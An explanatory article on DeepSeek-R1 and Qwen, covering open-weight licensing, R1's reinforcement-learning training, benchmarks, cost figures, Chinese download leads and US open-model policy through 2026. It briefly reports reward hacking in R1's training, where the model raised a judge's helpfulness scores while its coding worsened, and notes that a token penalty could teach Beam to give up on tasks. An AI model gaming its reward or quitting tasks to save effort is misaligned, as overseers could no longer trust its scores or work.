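# DeepSeek, Qwen and the US–China contest over open-weight AI models

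## Open weights and the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Since 2025 the leading publishers of such models have been Chinese companies, above all DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, and the Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. The turning point was DeepSeek's release on 20 January 2025 of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. In July 2025 the US government endorsed open models as a tool of national competition, and in 2026 policymakers in Washington debated whether to restrict the Chinese ones.

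### Weights, licenses and distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a computer uses the text so far and billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, to score every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to improve these scores. Anyone with the trained weights can run the model without asking its developer. They can also train it further, compress it or merge it with another model to produce a derivative model. OpenAI and most of its American rivals keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

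Open-source AI, in the stricter sense, requires developers to release the weights and enough information about the data and code for others to study the model and rebuild it. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who assess models for a European index of AI openness, argue that nobody can meaningfully inspect or understand a set of weights without the data and code. Companies, including DeepSeek, often use "open source" for open-weight models as well.

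A model's license determines what people may do with the weights they download. MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard software licenses, allow commercial use, modification and redistribution, and require little beyond keeping the license notice. Developers can also write their own terms, as Meta did for its Llama models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so a company that sells access to a closed model can forbid distillation in its terms of service but has trouble preventing it.

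DeepSeek's app is a hosted service, so whatever the user types goes to the company's servers. Someone who self-hosts, running the downloaded weights on their own or rented computers, sends DeepSeek nothing, but the weights still carry whatever training put into them, including any bias or refusal. The app also filters conversations with a system that is not part of the download. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes this system. A keyword list flags risky conversations, a second model reviews them against a set of standards that includes compliance with local laws and policies, and the system can then retract the reply. DeepSeek advises anyone offering R1 as a service to build something similar. Self-hosting the full model also takes far more computing power than a laptop has, and DeepSeek's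 sample instructions assume 16 data-center chips.

### DeepSeek and its rivals in late 2024

Meta's Llama was then the best-known family of open-weight models, and its largest model, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 went up to 72 billion and came in many smaller sizes. DeepSeek, founded in 2023 by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, was much less well known outside the field. Its first models had a conventional design, but V2, released in May 2024, introduced the more economical design that R1 inherited. When DeepSeek released V3 that December, it compared the model with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 as the leading open models, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed that V3 was the strongest open base model available.

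DeepSeek developed R1 under US export controls. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then introduced the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, which complied with the limits. The United States extended the restrictions to the H800 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 mainly on H800s.

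### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens to continue text but not yet trained as an assistant. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them, roughly one eighteenth, on any one token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025). It does this through a mixture-of-experts design. Most layers have 256 blocks of weights called routed experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. A small router scores the token against each routed expert and selects the eight with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. To keep the router from choosing the same few experts and leaving the rest unused, DeepSeek lowered overloaded experts in the ranking and raised underloaded ones after every training step.

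Little of this was new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, traces the design to Google's GShard in 2020 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral, and concludes that V3 was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek mainly contributed engineering improvements, such as doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduling the work so that chips calculated while data moved between them.

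In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, meaning trial and reward with no worked examples to imitate. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and each had an answer that a program could check. A solution to a maths problem earned a reward if the final answer matched the known one, and code earned a reward by passing tests. A smaller requirement was that the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no dependable way to grade them.

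For each question the model produced a group of 16 answers. The method, group relative policy optimization, compares every answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group, and Aᵢ is that answer's "advantage". If one of four answers is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model, which the team updated every 400 steps.

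An older method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network, similar in size to the model being trained, to estimate how well a half-written answer will turn out. Running the second network takes a lot of compute, and the estimate is hard to make when the model may reverse itself a thousand tokens later. Comparing answers within a group makes the second network unnecessary.

The formula also fails when every answer in a group is wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method needs a model that already guesses reasonably well. DeepSeek's early results support this. Its attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful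 improvement on the company's main maths test, and substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

The method worked very well with V3-Base. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero went from solving 15.6 percent of problems to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, although no one had asked for longer answers, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues read this as the model learning to reflect. Kambhampati has a good argument for doubting that. The reward depends on the final result, so every token on the way to a correct answer gets credit, including those in dead ends. The scores don't establish that the visible text faithfully records how the model reached its answer.

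R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning and did poorly outside checkable subjects. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a conversational first-person style.
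2. Reinforcement learning followed as before, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. The resulting model generated many solutions, and the team kept the correct and legible ones, about 600,000. With some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, these became the material for a second round of fine-tuning.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable questions with general requests, for which other models, trained to judge helpfulness and safety, supplied the reward.

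In that last round, DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs, the model had learned to get higher scores from the judge while getting worse at programming, a failure known as reward hacking.

Polishing the model lowered some of its scores. The AIME score fell from R1-Zero's 77.9 to 59.0 after stage one, then recovered to 79.8 by the end. The finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on a Chinese olympiad test and on graduate-level science questions. It improved mainly in usefulness. On one test of following exact instructions, the score rose from 46.6 to 83.3.

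### Scores against OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The scores that DeepSeek published for V3, R1 and o1 explain the reaction at the time, though all three models are now far behind the most capable ones.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
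| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models' scores don't come from one controlled test. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put R1 ahead on 5 of 11 benchmarks. Models may also have memorized benchmark questions. The AIME held in February 2025, after R1's release, is less likely to be affected, and R1 solved 75 percent of it while o1 solved 80 percent. R1 also did well in blind votes by users of Chatbot Arena,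 a public ranking site, where on 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model after the site adjusted for style. Calling R1 "on par" with o1 was fair for mathematics and contest programming but too generous for factual knowledge.

R1 showed its full reasoning, while OpenAI hid o1's, and it was much cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (DeepSeek, 2025), compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

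### The distilled models and the license

Along with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. Four started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version solved 72.6 percent of AIME 2024, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even the smallest model solved 28.9 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored well above the smallest model on graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and on LiveCodeBench, but had a lower Codeforces rating.

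For comparison, the team trained the plain 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it solved 47.0 percent. Copying a strong model's reasoning took less computing power and gave better results than having a small model discover its own. This was arguably the paper's most useful finding for anyone without a large cluster, and the license let them act on it.

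Before R1, DeepSeek had published its weights under its own license. Under that license, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB (a catalogue of software licenses), anyone passing on the model or a derivative had to include DeepSeek's use restrictions in their own agreements as enforceable provisions. Derivatives included models distilled from the original model's outputs. DeepSeek released R1's model files under the MIT license instead. The company said in its announcement, available in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that non-standard licenses had been a burden on developers. It also rewrote the separate user agreement covering outputs bought through its hosted service, so that customers could train other models on them.

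The distilled models come with slightly more restrictions than the headline license. According to the model card, as reproduced by the software company Modular, they also carry the licenses of their base models, which are Apache 2.0 for Qwen and Meta's own terms for Llama.

DeepSeek did not release its training datasets. It disclosed that it trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books, and the *Nature* supplement gives counts and a few samples of the later training material. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, found that the company had not even named its web crawler. DeepSeek did not release the training code either; the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry records that the R1 repository contains no code. The company later released some of its infrastructure software, which helps others run such models efficiently but doesn't let them rebuild R1.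 R1 is therefore open-weight but not open source by the stricter definition. The missing data also makes it hard for outsiders to settle the charge that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which the company denies.

### The $5.6 million figure

The number that traveled furthest in January 2025 came from the V3 report of the month before, and it covers V3 alone:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
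| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1-Zero, R1 and their data | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The hours are plausible. Spread over the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster, they come to about 57 days, which fits the company's account of a main run lasting under two months. The $2 is an assumed rental price, not an amount DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek also said that the total leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, failed attempts and the purchase of the chips. The $5.6 million is therefore the marginal cost of repeating one successful run for someone who already knows the method.

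The figure in the last row became public only in September 2025, with the *Nature* paper, and some coverage then reported that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000. That is the cost of turning V3-Base into R1, and it omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Adding the two figures gives about $5.9 million. Scientific American compared that total with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. If the rivals' figures include research and DeepSeek's don't, the real gap is smaller than this comparison suggests.

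### The market fall of 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, American technology shares fell steeply. Nvidia fell about 17 percent and lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. The V3 cost figure had been public for a month without any such effect, but DeepSeek now also had a model near the level of o1, in a free app that many people were trying. Investors appear to have concluded that if good AI needed so little computing, the American companies spending billions on chips had ordered too many.

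R1 was weak evidence that AI would need less computing power. Training a reasoning model costs little compared with training its base model, but running it is expensive because it generates so much text before answering. On a set of 2024 contest problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, compared with 711 tokens of output for GPT-4o. Cheaper training can also lead companies to train more.

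DeepSeek-R1 provided little evidence about the export controls in force when it was released, although many people read it as a verdict on them. It was trained on Nvidia H800s, which could legally be sold to China until late 2023, when tighter rules replaced those of 2022. The earlier rules had left Chinese companies a chip good enough to get within months of the American frontier, and skilled engineers could work around the slow connections meant to hold them back. DeepSeek's results also suggested that computing power still mattered. Its small models had failed where its large one succeeded, and its researchers wrote that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

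## How the US government came to back open models, 2024 to 2026

Before R1, American officials considered mainly whether publishing model weights would help the country's adversaries. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI said little about openness. It grouped open models with closed ones and called for testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them. It had found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it did not rule them out for later models.

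A few months later, reports that Chinese researchers had built military applications on Meta's Llama gave critics of that advice a concrete example. The reports showed that a publisher can't control who uses its weights. They were weaker evidence that withholding the weights would have helped, because Chinese companies were already publishing capable models of their own.

After R1, officials' concern shifted from China using American weights to Americans using Chinese ones. Some wanted to keep the Chinese models out. Within weeks, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state government devices, and members of Congress introduced bills to bar it from federal ones. Others wanted to out-compete China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, a remark quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with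 new open-weight models*. Lambert began campaigning for an "American DeepSeek".

### The open-model section of the Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration chose to compete. It published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a short section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The White House argued that start-ups can build on such models without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they can't send to a vendor. It added that academics need the weights, and often the training data, for rigorous experiments.

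These reasons apply to good open models from any developer. A start-up gets the same flexibility from Qwen, and Lambert noted that most start-ups building on open models were using Qwen. The White House's case for American models was that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and therefore have "geostrategic value". It wanted the leading ones to be "founded on American values".

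The administration left the decision to publish weights to each developer and promised only a "supportive environment". It recommended five actions:

1. Improve the financial market for computing power. A start-up that wanted 1,000 AI chips at a low price often had to commit for two or three years, according to Lambert. The White House proposed spot and forward markets like those for commodities, in which buyers can pay for immediate use or fix a price for later.
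2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program at the National Science Foundation.
3. Set up a lean, lasting operation to run NAIRR and connect more researchers and teachers to it.
4. Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development to guide federal spending.
5. Have NTIA bring companies and other interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

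The section sets no budget, deadline or capability target for an American open model, and it gives no agency the job of getting one built. Lambert, who welcomed the plan, noted that the executive branch has few ways to hand out money on its own, so the plan worked mostly as a signal to Congress and industry. He also criticized the NAIRR approach for spreading computing power across so many universities that none has enough to train a strong model. The White House cited researchers' need for training data but did not ask developers to release any.

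In the plan's section on free speech, the White House instructed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Lambert took the decision to test the models as a sign that the administration was unlikely to ban Qwen or DeepSeek soon. In *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative drew attention to a passage that could matter more for restrictions, where the administration said that the computing systems behind American AI data centers should be free of technology from foreign adversaries, including software.

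### Do popular open models give a country influence?

The White House did not explain how releasing free models produces geopolitical influence. The most plausible route is through developers' tools and habits. When many developers build on one family of models, they write software for it, publish derivative models and learn its quirks, which makes the publisher's next version the easiest to adopt. Research can follow the same pattern. The ATOM Project, the campaign that grew out of Lambert's idea, cites the example of Google, which invented and openly shared the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. The campaign argues that Chinese companies now share their research this way while American ones do so less and less, and that research leadership is passing to China as a result.

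Open models could also spread influence through any slant in their weights, and Lambert observed that Chinese open models often repeat simple official talking points. A third route is hardware. A company can design a model and a chip together, and if the model runs best on that hardware, its popularity may help to sell the hardware. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed its Ergo model and its Trainium3SR system together.

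Users can switch models because most programs send text to a model and receive text back, so replacing it often takes little more than adjusting prompts and testing again. Llama's decline is good evidence of this. In late 2024 it was the best-known open model family in the world, roughly the position the White House hoped to win for American models. By July 2025, Lambert was describing Qwen as the usual choice of start-ups. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a company statement from July 2026, presents freedom from lock-in as a main attraction of open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models and benefits from their spread, but if the company is right, the same freedom limits the influence of whoever publishes them.

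A government can't use published weights as leverage the way it uses chips. Washington can order a company to stop selling chips abroad or to cut foreign customers off from a hosted service, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The publisher can only stop releasing new versions, which leaves users with an aging model and gives them a reason to try a competitor's.

Developers also earn little from giving weights away. Lambert said this was a large part of why so few American open models existed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, mentions open-weight companies that struggled to raise capital because investors disliked the economics. Companies that sell something else, such as cloud services or chips, are best placed to keep publishing weights.

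The hardware argument is the weakest of these. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, and anyone who runs a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware adds to demand for an American product. The argument about values is stronger, since most users won't notice a subtle slant, although they can test for one and retrain the model. Open models probably bring a country some influence, but the country has to win it again with each new release.

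Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the administration's support for open models as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. American start-ups' use of DeepSeek's model had also disturbed officials. Publishing fewer American weights would give Chinese developers less to learn from, but would also leave American start-ups with fewer alternatives to DeepSeek.

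Critics abroad said Washington wanted other countries to depend on American AI. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, focused on the plan's "full-stack" export packages, which bundle hardware, models, software, applications and standards for sale to other countries. It compared the likely result to the dominance of Microsoft Office. But Chatham House also thought that countries such as the UK could build their own industries on open American models without upsetting an ally. If so, the export packages and the support for open models partly work against each other, because a customer who has a model's weights has less need for the rest of the package.

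### First releases and research money

In early August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2 more than five years earlier. The larger one performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini on core reasoning and could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). The Action Plan, published two weeks before the release, did not prompt it, since OpenAI had already announced its intention in March.

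The government provided modest funding. That same August, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, split about evenly between them, to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that publishes its data and code as well as its weights. The Energy Department later started a Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. In June 2026, House members circulated a draft bill that would make NAIRR permanent, but FedScoop reported that they had not said whether they would introduce it.

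Nvidia became the most persistent large American publisher of open models. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, described Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra as the highest-scoring American open model in mid-2026. Nvidia also releases much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given to a Harvard class in October. The lecture included a timeline of key open-weight models. Nine of its ten entries since the start of 2025 are Chinese, and the other is the American gpt-oss. The selection reflects the judgment of one researcher, who campaigns for more American models, but it suggests that little had changed in the year after the plan.

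### Federal measures in 2026

After an executive order of 2 June 2026 on catastrophic AI risks, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would cover the top products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open models. The White House had not yet published the framework when those people spoke.

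An exemption spares small developers a burden, and at the time open models were less capable than the best closed ones. But Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. On that estimate, an exempt model could match the capabilities that had made a closed model worth checking within months, and its developer could not recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

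The White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 names 15 critical technology areas, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy, but does not mention open weights or open-source software anywhere in its 24 pages (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission may mean little, since the strategy's lists are explicitly not comprehensive and the White House science office was still due to produce a separate AI plan. Still, the administration left open models out of its stated security priorities a year after crediting them with geostrategic value.

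Congress took up the subject within days. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would identify barriers to adopting American open models and work with companies to remove them. It would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks such as data exposure, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American models. To qualify as American, a model must come from US persons and not from entities that an adversary country controls.

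Unlike the Action Plan, the bill would require the government to compare the two countries' models on an ongoing basis. Evans's summary mentions no subsidy for training a model. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the bill as a sign of anxiety in Washington and blamed a few Silicon Valley companies for keeping American AI closed.

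Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that more American open-source AI was key to countering China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Hedlin proposed funding it through an advance market commitment, in which the government would set performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open model met them. The government would pay only on delivery, but the promise would help developers raise private money beforehand. Hedlin estimated that this would take tens of billions of dollars, far more than the administration had offered. He also suggested that closed companies sell open ones the right to distill their models.

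### Beam, Muse Spark Open and Ergo

The strongest American releases came in the last months of 2026, from companies with commercial reasons to publish. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. A day later Reflection AI, a New York start-up, released the weights of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them on each token. Reflection offered Beam to Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or aren't allowed to (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). The company already had deals with several US government agencies, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026).

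The companies' own scores put both models below the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, described how Reflection tried to compete on cost. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug costs 3 cents per fix, while one that charges $2 but needs only 10,000 tokens costs 2 cents. Reflection therefore penalized Beam for unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Such a penalty can teach a model to give up, since failing takes fewer tokens than solving the problem, and the company countered this with a training run of more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Its claim to lower costs was hard to judge at release because it had not set a price and its chart of scores against token use left out DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best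 known for efficiency.

The licenses differ too. Reflection released Beam under Apache 2.0. Meta requires products built on its model to display the model's name, and companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to it. Beam and R1 are therefore legally simpler to use.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, after customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its competitors, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot and GLM 5.3 from China's Z.ai:

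| Model | Developer | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
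| Beam | Reflection (US) | 26.4 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

AI SWE is a private Amazon test of software engineering. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public coding tests. AutomationBench-AA tests professional work, and its scores come from an independent leaderboard.

Ergo was clearly the best American open model in this comparison, and it beat GLM 5.3 on 11 of Amazon's 12 tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests, by a wide margin on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests. Amazon argues that its private tests are fairer because it kept their data out of training, which does guard against memorized answers. But the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses and outsiders can't check them, so the public results are the safer guide. Ergo was faster and slightly cheaper than Kimi, averaging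 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on AI SWE, compared with Kimi's 21.7 minutes and $1.58.

Two days after the release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models had taken to match closed models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Ergo was 177 days behind.

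## How far Chinese open models have spread, and how good they are

### How Qwen overtook Llama

Chinese open models had led in downloads for more than a year by the time Ergo and its American rivals appeared. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Most of the Chinese total came from Qwen, which overtook Llama in September 2025 and led it by 942 million downloads to 476 million by March 2026.

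Alibaba publishes each generation of Qwen in many sizes and in quick succession. According to Qwen's release log, the team published a 397-billion-parameter model on 16 February 2026, three mid-sized models on 24 February, and four models with between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters on 2 March. The smallest models can run on a laptop, while the larger ones suit companies with servers. Most of these models carried the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and modification with few conditions.

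Llama once had similar advantages. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success to its range of sizes and a license they describe as permissive. But developers largely ignored Llama 4, released in April 2025, and Meta released few models after it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Llama's share of open-model traffic fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero by August.

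Developers who adapt models switched to Qwen earlier than those who only download them, starting with Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. A large stock of derivatives attracts more users because someone with an unusual task is more likely to find a Qwen version already adapted to it. Even DeepSeek added to the stock by training Qwen on R1's answers. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1 itself.

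DeepSeek mostly publishes a few very large models. It has 47 percent of tracked downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, while Qwen leads among those with fewer than 10 billion, with 44 percent. Few people can run a model of R1's size themselves, so many use it through a company that hosts it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6 percent of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in June 2025 and still had 31.1 percent in January 2026.

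### Downloads and users

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small Qwen model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a cloud company that fetches R1 once and serves it to a million customers adds one. This method inflates the numbers for small models, which make up about three-quarters of the total. It also leaves out other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives of Qwen across both sites, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

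*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tries to exclude automated traffic. It uses Hugging Face's internal records, counts at most one download of a model per user per day, and leaves out models more than a year old because outdated software keeps fetching them. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8 percent. Most of the remaining downloads were of models from individuals and international online groups.

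This lead is much narrower than the one in *The ATOM Report*, partly because Longpre and colleagues also counted image, speech and other kinds of models. They also reversed the order of the two Chinese leaders, putting DeepSeek (9.6 percent) ahead of Qwen (4.6 percent). Repeated automatic downloads of small Qwen models probably explain part of the difference. Repackaged copies may explain another part, since the ranking credits them to whoever repackaged them. Qwen's lead in raw downloads therefore overstates its lead in users, although its share of derivatives is harder to discount because someone has to make each one.

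Research papers provide evidence of actual use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers and used text classifiers to separate those that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. Of the 16,125 such papers in the first half of 2026, 44 percent used an open-weight family, and 49.9 percent of those used Qwen. Qwen's share of all single-family papers was therefore 22 percent, half of GPT's 44 percent.

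Much of this use is in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that a paper with a Chinese affiliation had a 37.1 percent chance of using a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent for a paper with no visible link to China. The second figure was 0.3 percent in 2023, so use has grown abroad too. The split is uncertain because Dunivin could identify an institution's country for only about 40 percent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, and scientists may choose different models than businesses do.

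Commercial use is harder to measure. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that US patents often name Llama and ChatGPT but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at American companies do discuss the Chinese models in their papers, so the companies may prefer not to name them in legal documents. On OpenRouter, by contrast, seven of the ten busiest models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness. But Longpre and colleagues declined to use OpenRouter's data because its users are a limited group and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

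Neither a model's country of origin nor its capability guarantees adoption. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found that it had a tenth of R1's downloads and less than a twentieth of gpt-oss's in its first month.

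### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists several commercial reasons for releasing open weights. Free weights bring a little-known company attention abroad, which helps it attract investors and staff, and people who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. A company with too few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, but if its weights are public, other companies can serve them on their own hardware. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices.

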